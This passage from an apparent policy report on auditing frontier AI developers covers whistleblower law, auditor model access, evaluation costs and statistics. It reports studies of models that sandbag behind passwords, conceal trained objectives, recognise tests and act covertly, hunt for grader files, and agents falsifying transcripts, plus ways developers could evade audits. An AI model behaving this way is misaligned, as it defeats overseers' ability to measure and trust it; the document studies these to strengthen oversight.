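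The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it could not describe without revealing more confidential information. It also signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the feared break between them did not happen. But fair or not, the dismissals affect other staff. An engineer invited to speak to an auditor knows that the last well-known liaison lost his job, and that he says nobody told him which of his messages were unacceptable.

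### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting problems, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

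A broken promise in a safety framework can meet this test, because SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose a safety engineer at such a company learns that a colleague loaded the model before the officer signed. If the published framework requires the signature first, the law may well protect the engineer for reporting the breach.

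SB 53 protects disclosures only when they are made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list leaves out private auditors, including evaluators who work in the company's offices on a company laptop, because they are still not employees. SB 53 would therefore protect the engineer for telling the attorney general about a problem, but not for telling METR the same thing.

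The difference matters if the company later dismisses the engineer. In a lawsuit under SB 53, once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Without that protection, the engineer is in a much weaker position, because most American employment is at will, so an employer may dismiss someone for any lawful reason.

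The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they disclose a trade secret in a lawsuit filing made under seal.

An ordinary audit interview fails this test because the auditor is normally neither an official nor a lawyer, and because the interview is meant to check compliance in general, not solely to report a suspected violation. The statute does cover disclosures made "directly or indirectly" to an official, so an employee might claim that the auditor was only an intermediary. It also refers to "an attorney" without requiring that the lawyer be the employee's own, so an audit firm could have its lawyer receive the information. An employee would be unwise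 to rely on either argument without legal advice. The immunity also covers only liability for the disclosure, and does not stop a company from dismissing the person who made it.

The company's permission is therefore the main protection for staff who talk to a private auditor. Disclosing a trade secret with the owner's consent is not misappropriation, and an employee who answers questions on the company's instructions has not broken its confidentiality rules. The permission has to be specific to give much protection. Korbak evidently had permission to talk to METR, and the dispute was over how he had done it.

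GovAI recommends agreeing on legal protections before an assessment begins. For interviews, the company could give each employee a letter that names the auditor, the subjects and the permitted channels, and promises not to punish honest answers within those limits. The letter should go to the employee personally, because the employee may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the contract between the company and the auditor. The auditor could also ask the company to notify it, with written reasons, if anyone who took part is dismissed or disciplined during the audit or for some months afterwards.

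## Model access beyond sending queries

Records and interviews can show when the officer signed and what the officer had read, but the auditor has to test the model to check whether its cyber score was correct or whether safeguard S works, because staff may have run a poor test and recorded it accurately. The auditor's depth of access to the model determines which tests are possible.

### Eight steps of access

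| Access | New question the auditor can answer | New risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the released product refuse dangerous requests? | Very little, since anyone can already query it |
| Safeguards removed | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | An evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's login, could use it in an attack |
| Raw chain of thought | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Competitors could train on the reasoning if it leaked in bulk |
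| Output probabilities | How likely is a rare answer? | Outsiders could work out details of the architecture |
| Activations | Does the model register a test without writing so? | Easier reverse engineering and better-aimed attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little training bring out a hidden ability? | A dangerous version now exists, along with the data to recreate it |
| Weights | Does any other analysis change the result? | Theft of the whole model |
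| Checkpoints from training | When did an ability or behaviour appear, and did it later vanish from view? | Exposure of training methods |

The order is approximate. For example, an auditor can query a checkpoint without seeing any internals, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access.

A developer can remove safeguards in two ways. It can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, or it can switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. With both options, the auditor can find out which layer stops an attack. For example, if 2 of 100 attacks succeed with all safeguards on and 60 succeed with the classifiers off, the classifiers were stopping 58 attacks that the model did not refuse. If only 3 succeed with the classifiers off, the model refuses the other 97 without them, and the classifiers stop only one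 more.

A model's chain of thought helps explain a low score, because the model may write there that it is declining the task or that it suspects a test. This evidence may not always be available. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

Access to output probabilities lets an auditor measure rare results with fewer queries. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about cyberattacks with a probability of 3%. If an auditor who can only sample answers asks 100 times, the estimate will have a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points, and there is a 5% chance that the correct answer will never appear. An auditor who can see the probabilities can read off the 3% from a single query. This works less well for a long agent task,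 because a model can complete it in too many ways for an auditor to add up the probabilities.

Auditors with access to activations can use probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern inside the network, such as one associated with deception. Fine-tuning lets auditors check whether an ability is missing or suppressed. Charnock and colleagues distinguish ordinary fine-tuning on the evaluator's data from fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what training should improve. They group custom-loss fine-tuning with white-box access.

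Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model's weights. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. Auditors seldom need a copy, and the weights are what developers most fear losing.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because a backdoor or a missing safety control would persist and affect every later user. That applies to a model in service, but users are unaffected if the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes. The copy still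 needs protection while it exists. The report also gives ordinary querying a high rating for one risk, the discovery of ways around safeguards, so even query access needs some security.

### The 2024 argument and later tests of it

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outsiders had audited the leading proprietary models only by querying them, with at most limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was insufficient. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will expose a fault. Such black-box tests had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger). A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently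 by using gradients, which show how small changes to an input or a weight would alter the output.

Two years later, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had still not piloted white-box access on closed models. Much of the newer evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one such game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only an interface. This supports Casper and colleagues only weakly, because just one team lacked the deeper access. That team had neither the weights nor the training data,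 so the result can't show which of the two mattered.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations prepared five models for investigators to classify. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys. Some of the models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and apply probes. They classified one model correctly, missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

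The black-box methods failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. Probes did better, but the decoys' unusual behavior also triggered them. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the decoys too, so the investigators could not use the improvement to tell sandbaggers from decoys.

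A compliance auditor may not need to know why a reported score was too low. If brief fine-tuning raises a cyber score from 35 to 52 and the threshold is 40, the reported score understated what the model can do. But the framework has to specify whether the score before or after fine-tuning counts. Otherwise the company can reply that it measured what it had promised to. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model withholds in pursuit of its own goals.

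*AuditBench* provides the best evidence that deeper access is not always better. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of an open model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model, with a different set of tools each time, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

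White-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The agent often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or saw the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis.

These results don't show that a public interface is enough, because the most successful tools depended on writing the start of the model's answer or dropping the chat format, and a chat window allows neither. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, and a stronger one might make better use of activations. Auditors should ask for flexible querying first, and for internals only when they have people or tools able to interpret them.

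### Models that recognise tests

Black-box results are weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass an audit and misbehave in use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would accept.

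Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on whether awareness of being tested changes how OpenAI's o3 behaves. When researchers removed reasoning about being in a test from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They had to edit the model's reasoning partway through, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

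An auditor who can read only a model's chain of thought will miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written awareness at a rate of 0.8%. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, it also found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%.

Apollo Research asks for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let evaluators suppress the internal signals associated with being in a test, where the developer already does this itself. It wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access that the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in this because it performs these evaluations, but equal access is a sound principle for a compliance audit, since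 an auditor who can't steer the model can't run the same test as a company that steered it to get its published result.

### Access during training

Even full access to the finished model may come too late to detect scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses on this problem, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. A finished model could evade detection if it misbehaved only when it could get away with it and researchers could not follow its reasoning. Its earlier checkpoints might have been less careful or reasoned more openly.

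Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test versions from different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or the evaluator can query the checkpoints directly. The second is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on odd results.
- **Data inspections** examine what went into training, such as example answers, practice environments and the scoring rules that rewarded the model. They can show whether the developer repeatedly rewarded a bad behaviour by mistake.
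- **Process reviews** examine how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose staff see alarming reasoning, train on more pleasant-looking reasoning, and repeat this ten times. Each fix may be sensible, but together they may have taught the model to hide the reasoning rather than stop it.

Training data and chains of thought are mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect them by keeping them on its own machines and limiting how much leaves. Those limits work less well for a training technique, which may fit in two sentences that an evaluator can't unlearn after reading. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The developer could also run the evaluator's search prompts over the data and return only the scores, though the evaluator would almost certainly need some raw data to refine the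 prompts.

The case for these assessments is still partly speculative. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen a fully fledged schemer on which to validate the methods. Auditors can also use checkpoints to check compliance, which is simpler and doesn't require a theory of scheming. Suppose the finished model scores 52 on the cyber test, and the company says the model crossed the threshold of 40 only in the last week of training. If the auditor tests a checkpoint from three weeks earlier and it scores 44, any internal use of that checkpoint needed a sign-off too.

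### What "appropriate" access could mean

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't list what that includes. It describes three standards that could qualify, and Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) to match each.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
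| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling controls and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom loss functions and full access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, the model's tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds test methods and deployment settings | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, contents of datasets, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
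| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as black-box access with "minimal information", which understates what AL1 involves. Evaluators given a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time for their access to qualify as AL1. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide, because existing legal and technical safeguards can probably manage its risks.

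The levels are a proposal with no official standing under the code. Their content is also unsettled, as Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but move raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, and an auditor of the sign-off might need the internal reports of AL3 but only the model access of AL1. Charnock and colleagues allow such mixtures, so an access agreement should set model access, information and time separately.

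### Questions that need no weights

Compliance auditors should probably ask for less model access than researchers usually do, because many commitments concern conduct, such as publishing a report on time, testing every new model or restricting who can use it. Brundage and colleagues describe a second grade of assurance that is enough to confirm that a company followed its release procedure and includes only grey-box access. White-box access to all models begins at the third grade.

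Auditors can also test some safeguards without access to the model's weights. If a safeguard monitors network activity, an auditor can direct the model to attempt a mock attack and see whether the safeguard blocks it. The auditor would learn nothing about the safeguard from the weights, because it is a separate system. Each unnecessary permission also takes time to arrange and creates another way for information to leak.

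This argument is weakest for the claim that the score is correct. If the model may be holding back, better records of the same flawed test don't help, and Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning is the most useful next step. The developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface, so the auditor doesn't need to hold the weights. For each claim, a sensible auditor would write down what result from deeper access would change the verdict, and wouldn't request that access if no result would.

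### Confirming that it is the same model

All these tests are wasted if the company gives the auditor one model and uses another. To rule this out, the auditor can compare the two models' files or behaviour.

An auditor can compare the tested model with the model in use by hashing the weights of both. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. The auditor should compute the hashes, or watch an engineer do so, since a company could otherwise copy the expected value into a report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an automated version using a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The system hashes the weights at startup, then signs statements that tie each output to that hash. Each statement includes a new number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old statement.

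A matching hash covers only the weights, not the system prompt, filters or sampling settings. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that systems also attest to these settings and to the code that runs the model, and record every change in a tamper-evident log. A different hash doesn't prove that a model behaves meaningfully differently. Companies often run a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power. Its hash will differ from the original's even if its answers are nearly the same, so the auditor then needs to compare how the two behave.

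Researchers developed many of the behavioural tests to help customers who suspect that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several detection methods and ways to evade them, including substituting the model on only some requests. If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, the chance that 50 requests all reach the right one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The auditor will almost certainly receive some answers from the wrong model, but has to recognise them among the rest.

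*API-TAIL* (2026) detects model substitution by looking for answers that the declared model would be unusually unlikely to give, after allowing for legitimate differences in how providers run it. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests costing cents, and met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested. For a closed model, the auditor would need the developer to run the tested version as a reference and supply its output probabilities.

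A dishonest company could recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. In a compliance audit, the prompts should also go through an ordinary employee's account, because the commitment concerns the version that staff and internal agents use. A model with a backdoor could still pass by answering normally unless a prompt contains its trigger, so behavioural tests can supplement hash checks but not replace them.

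For the invented commitment, the auditor would check that the same hash appears in the test record for S, the officer's approval and the cluster log, then recompute it from the stored file. A few hundred prompts to the internal service could show whether staff are using that model now, but not which model was running on 5 March. Verifying that part of the claim depends on whether the cluster recorded the hash when it loaded the model.

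## Compute, test data and time to repeat the developer's tests

An auditor who has matched the hashes knows which model the developer tested, but not whether the score is right. The auditor can check the score by recomputing it from saved transcripts, rerunning the developer's test, or running a new test. Recomputing usually requires far fewer resources than the other two, and it is sometimes enough to settle the question without any access to the model.

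| | Recompute the score | Rerun the developer's test | Run a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can catch | Marking errors, omitted tasks, refusals counted as inability | Lucky runs, selective reporting, settings that differ from the report | Flaws in the test itself, or a model trained on the answers |
| Compute | Almost none if a script marks the answers | The cost of the original test, multiplied by the number of repeats | The same, plus trial runs |
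| Rate limits (caps on use per minute) | Rarely matter | High enough to finish in the time allowed | High for tests of ability, ordinary for tests of how the company spots abuse |
| Tooling | Transcripts, answer key and scoring code | Prompts, settings, test environment and the software that runs the agent | The auditor's own tasks and scoring, connected to the company's model |
| Engineering help | An hour or two to explain the files | Someone to fix faults in the set-up | Someone to connect the systems and switch safeguards on and off |
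| Working days | 1 to 3 | 5 to 10 | 20 or more |

The times are rough estimates for a test of about 50 agent tasks when the records are in good order. In an agent task, the model works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser.

### Recomputing a score

Suppose the invented developer's cyber test has 50 tasks and the threshold is 40%. The company reports that the model solved 19 tasks, or 38%. Without running the model again, the auditor reads the transcripts and finds that the scoring code rejected two correct answers because each ended in a stray space. The corrected score is 21 out of 50, or 42%, so the model needed a sign-off.

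Faults in grading and test design also affect well-known public tests. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team declared one of its tests solved after switching Claude Opus 4.5 to a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and correcting several grading errors by hand. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of a customer-service test. On two other tests, about 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment.

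Marking is expensive if an AI model has to do it. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 research papers, which costs about $8,000 in model use with OpenAI's o1. Marking the results with a small model adds $1,320, while marking them with o1 would add about $16,600 ($830 per paper), about twice the cost of the runs.

A common file format would save each new auditor time in understanding a developer's files. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes one for evaluation results, so that other people can compare, reproduce and reuse them. A developer is unlikely to publish transcripts of successful cyberattacks, but it could still store them in this format internally.

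Recomputing works only if the transcripts are genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Recomputing also can't correct a weak test. If the company stopped each run after 20 steps, the auditor can see from the transcripts that the model was still working, but not whether it would have succeeded by step 60.

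### Rerunning the test

Rerunning an agent test is expensive because every step requires at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a software-engineering test at a few hundred dollars for a frontier model. Costs vary with the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens (word fragments) the agent may use. According to Hugging Face, one run of a 50-task coding test costs between $4 and $1,600.

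Matching the developer's spending is not enough to reproduce its result. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. The auditor also needs the developer's scaffold and settings, because without them any difference in the score could come from the set-up.

Even an exact rerun will rarely give the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs by six agent systems and found that scores from single passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. If the developer reported 38% and the auditor gets 41%, the developer may have reported its result honestly, and the model's average could still be on either side of the 40% threshold.

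Running the tests several times gives a better estimate of the average, but each pass costs as much as the first. The Princeton team spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight passes would cost about $320,000. An auditor can spend much less by repeating only the test that determines whether the commitment applies.

The framework should also specify whether success is measured on a single attempt, at least once in several attempts, or on every attempt. Customers want an agent that succeeds every time, and on one customer-service test a success rate of 60% on a single attempt fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight attempts. An attacker needs only one success, and a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A developer could therefore report the 10% rate accurately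 and still give readers a poor idea of the danger.

Auditors can save money by rerunning only some of the tasks. For question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut computing costs by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the best reported saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from using only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. Choosing agent tasks this way suits a leaderboard better than an audit, because a compliance auditor needs to compare a score with a fixed threshold, and leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks can change the score.

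A partial rerun can also miss a whole type of task, a risk that *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) identifies in its analysis of public agent tests. An auditor who reruns only the cheapest half of the cyber test, for example, may get mostly website attacks and hardly any of the long network intrusions that worry the company most. Drawing tasks at random from each type avoids this.

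### Running a new test

A rerun repeats any flaw in the original test. If the model saw the answers during training, it will score well again. If the tasks were unsuited to the threat, the new score will be as uninformative as the old one. To find such problems, the auditor needs tasks that the developer did not write and has not seen.

Keeping those tasks secret is difficult, because an auditor who uses the company's interface sends the company every prompt. Developers can promise not to store the prompts, but the auditor usually has to trust them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google DeepMind tried with outside partners. The partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the test prompts and the partners could not see the model's weights.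 According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the prompts came from non-public sets belonging to Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, a body that develops AI benchmarks.

An auditor can reuse secret prompts on later models instead of writing new ones each time. The pilot sent sets of prompts to a fairly small model, but a test of safeguard S would also need a mock network, tools and the company's monitoring system. Fitting these into a sealed environment would be considerably harder.

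Writing the tasks may cost more than running them. If an expert takes two hours to design and check one mock attack, 300 attacks take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. AI models can now write many of the tasks, but someone still has to check that each task is solvable and the scoring works. This work is the main reason a new test takes a month or more, unless the auditor brings one that is ready.

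High rate limits do not suit every test. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may need unrestricted use to test a system, but that special treatment would undermine a test of the company's platform-wide measures against abuse. If S monitors staff accounts for unusual activity, the auditor should attack through an ordinary staff account with the usual limits.

### How many clean runs are enough

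Suppose the auditor launches *n* independent mock attacks and S blocks them all. If S misses a share *p* of such attacks, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The cut-off is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

With no misses in 300 trials, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that S misses fewer than about 1% of such attacks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. At an assumed $50 per agent run, the cost rises from $15,000 to $150,000. That price is plausible, since the coding test costs up to $32 per task and each PaperBench attempt costs about $400.

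The stronger claim may be worth the money. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With a 0.1% miss rate, the chance is about 10%.

If S misses once in 300 trials, the auditor can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 470 trials in total, with no second miss. The auditor should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would lead them to overstate their confidence. If the company repairs S after a miss, the count has to start again, since the earlier trials tested a different safeguard.

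The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor tries 30 kinds of attack ten times each, and each kind either always works or always fails, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 30 independent ones. They support a miss rate below about 10%, and still cost $15,000.

Some repetition is still useful, because models often respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small open model to see whether it would refuse. A single sample matched the majority result only 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. Even three may make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also began with three, and several models showed no failures on most prompts, but this did not establish that they would be reliable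 in sustained use. An auditor who can afford 300 runs should probably use most of them on different attacks and the rest to repeat the attacks that came closest to success.

Auditors can learn more from better attacks than from extra runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind under different tests. Suppose a skilled team would break a faulty safeguard 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the safeguard is faulty fall by a factor of nine. Now suppose the auditor uses a fixed set of prompts that causes harm once in 1,000 tries with a faulty safeguard and once in 2,000 with a sound one. The auditor would need to run about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to learn as much. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones exactly.

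For very rare failures, no realistic number of runs is enough. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 trials without a failure would do little to distinguish a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 from a rate half as high. A developer that claims a catastrophic failure is rarer than this needs other evidence, such as an argument based on the safeguard's design.

Rate limits can leave an auditor short of time even when it has enough money. If each agent run uses 2 million tokens, 3,000 runs use 6 billion. At a rate limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, they would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running. An auditor with only a week would finish about 1,000 runs, which could at best support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.3%. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. A limit ten times higher would cut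 the time for 3,000 runs to about two days, if the auditor had enough machines to run many test environments at once.

### Whether data can replace access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for limited model access with more data or compute. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied what information each network received, how many examples it had and how large it was. They use "compute" to mean the size of the network, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 parameters. A laptop can train networks this small, so the results can't be used to estimate how much money an auditor needs to rerun agent tests.

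**Estimating a fairness gap.** A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, such as male and female loan applicants. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of various sizes, and had a detector estimate each one's gap using its responses to between 4 and 100 queries. With medium and large detectors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

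**Detecting manipulated responses.** In this test, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to be as similar as possible to the real one while producing the opposite answer. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers and measured the detector's success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

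With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the detector stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of this access, the detector averaged only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger detector rarely helped. The detector had no reference copy of the model to compare against.

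**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each transcript contained a true-or-false question and the model's reply, and in some cases the model had hidden instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC for the smallest and largest sets of transcripts.

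| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The detector did slightly better with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts than with 3,000 transcripts and no such access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to its score on average. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035, even with 3,000 transcripts. The value of access also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

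With all the data and full access, average performance fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the detector had learned from to 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, a model given a harmful request gave a different answer from its usual one, and detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made detectors with access to hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie, perhaps because they learned features specific to the original lies. Larger detectors improved performance by only 0.03 on average.

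This is a serious problem for auditors, who seldom know in advance how a model might deceive them. If a company offered thousands of labelled transcripts instead of access to internals, the auditor's detector would do well on similar transcripts but could miss the behaviour that mattered. A varied set of 500 examples would probably be more useful than 3,000 of one kind.

The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to a real audit. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the lie detectors learned from a benchmark rather than from deception in actual use. The trade-off plots show the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen using the test data, so an auditor who trains one detector would probably do worse. But a better method might achieve more with the same access. The experiments are most useful as a reason to specify data and access together for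 each claim the auditor wants to check.

### Who pays

The 3,000 runs would cost $150,000, a quarter to a half of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest grade. Few outside groups can easily afford this. Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists who try to test frontier agents are now limited by their budgets before their technical skill. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise describes external evaluators as having significant resource constraints.

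Donors cover part of the cost. METR relies on donations, but accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, specifically for computing power.

Audited companies often give auditors credits to use their models free of charge. METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, including roughly $400,000 in credits for its Hugging Face investigation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

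Credits threaten an auditor's independence less than cash does, because the auditor can't pay salaries with them. They also cost the developer less than their list price. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so even a well-funded auditor needs its permission to run one. An auditor that refused all credits would mostly end up running fewer tests.

The risk is greater when the auditor uses the credits for other work. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them could disrupt projects unrelated to the audit. A company could also use credits to limit what the auditor finds, for example by offering enough for 300 runs when testing the claim takes 3,000. But access to future models probably gives developers more leverage than credits do. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead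 to their losing this access, and free compute adds to that pressure.

Other sources of money could weaken the link between the auditor and the company. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, funds run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that they might require audits before they cover AI companies or large businesses that depend on AI. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. But insurers have their own biases and may care little about harms their policies exclude. Little evidence shows which of these funding sources works best, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one.

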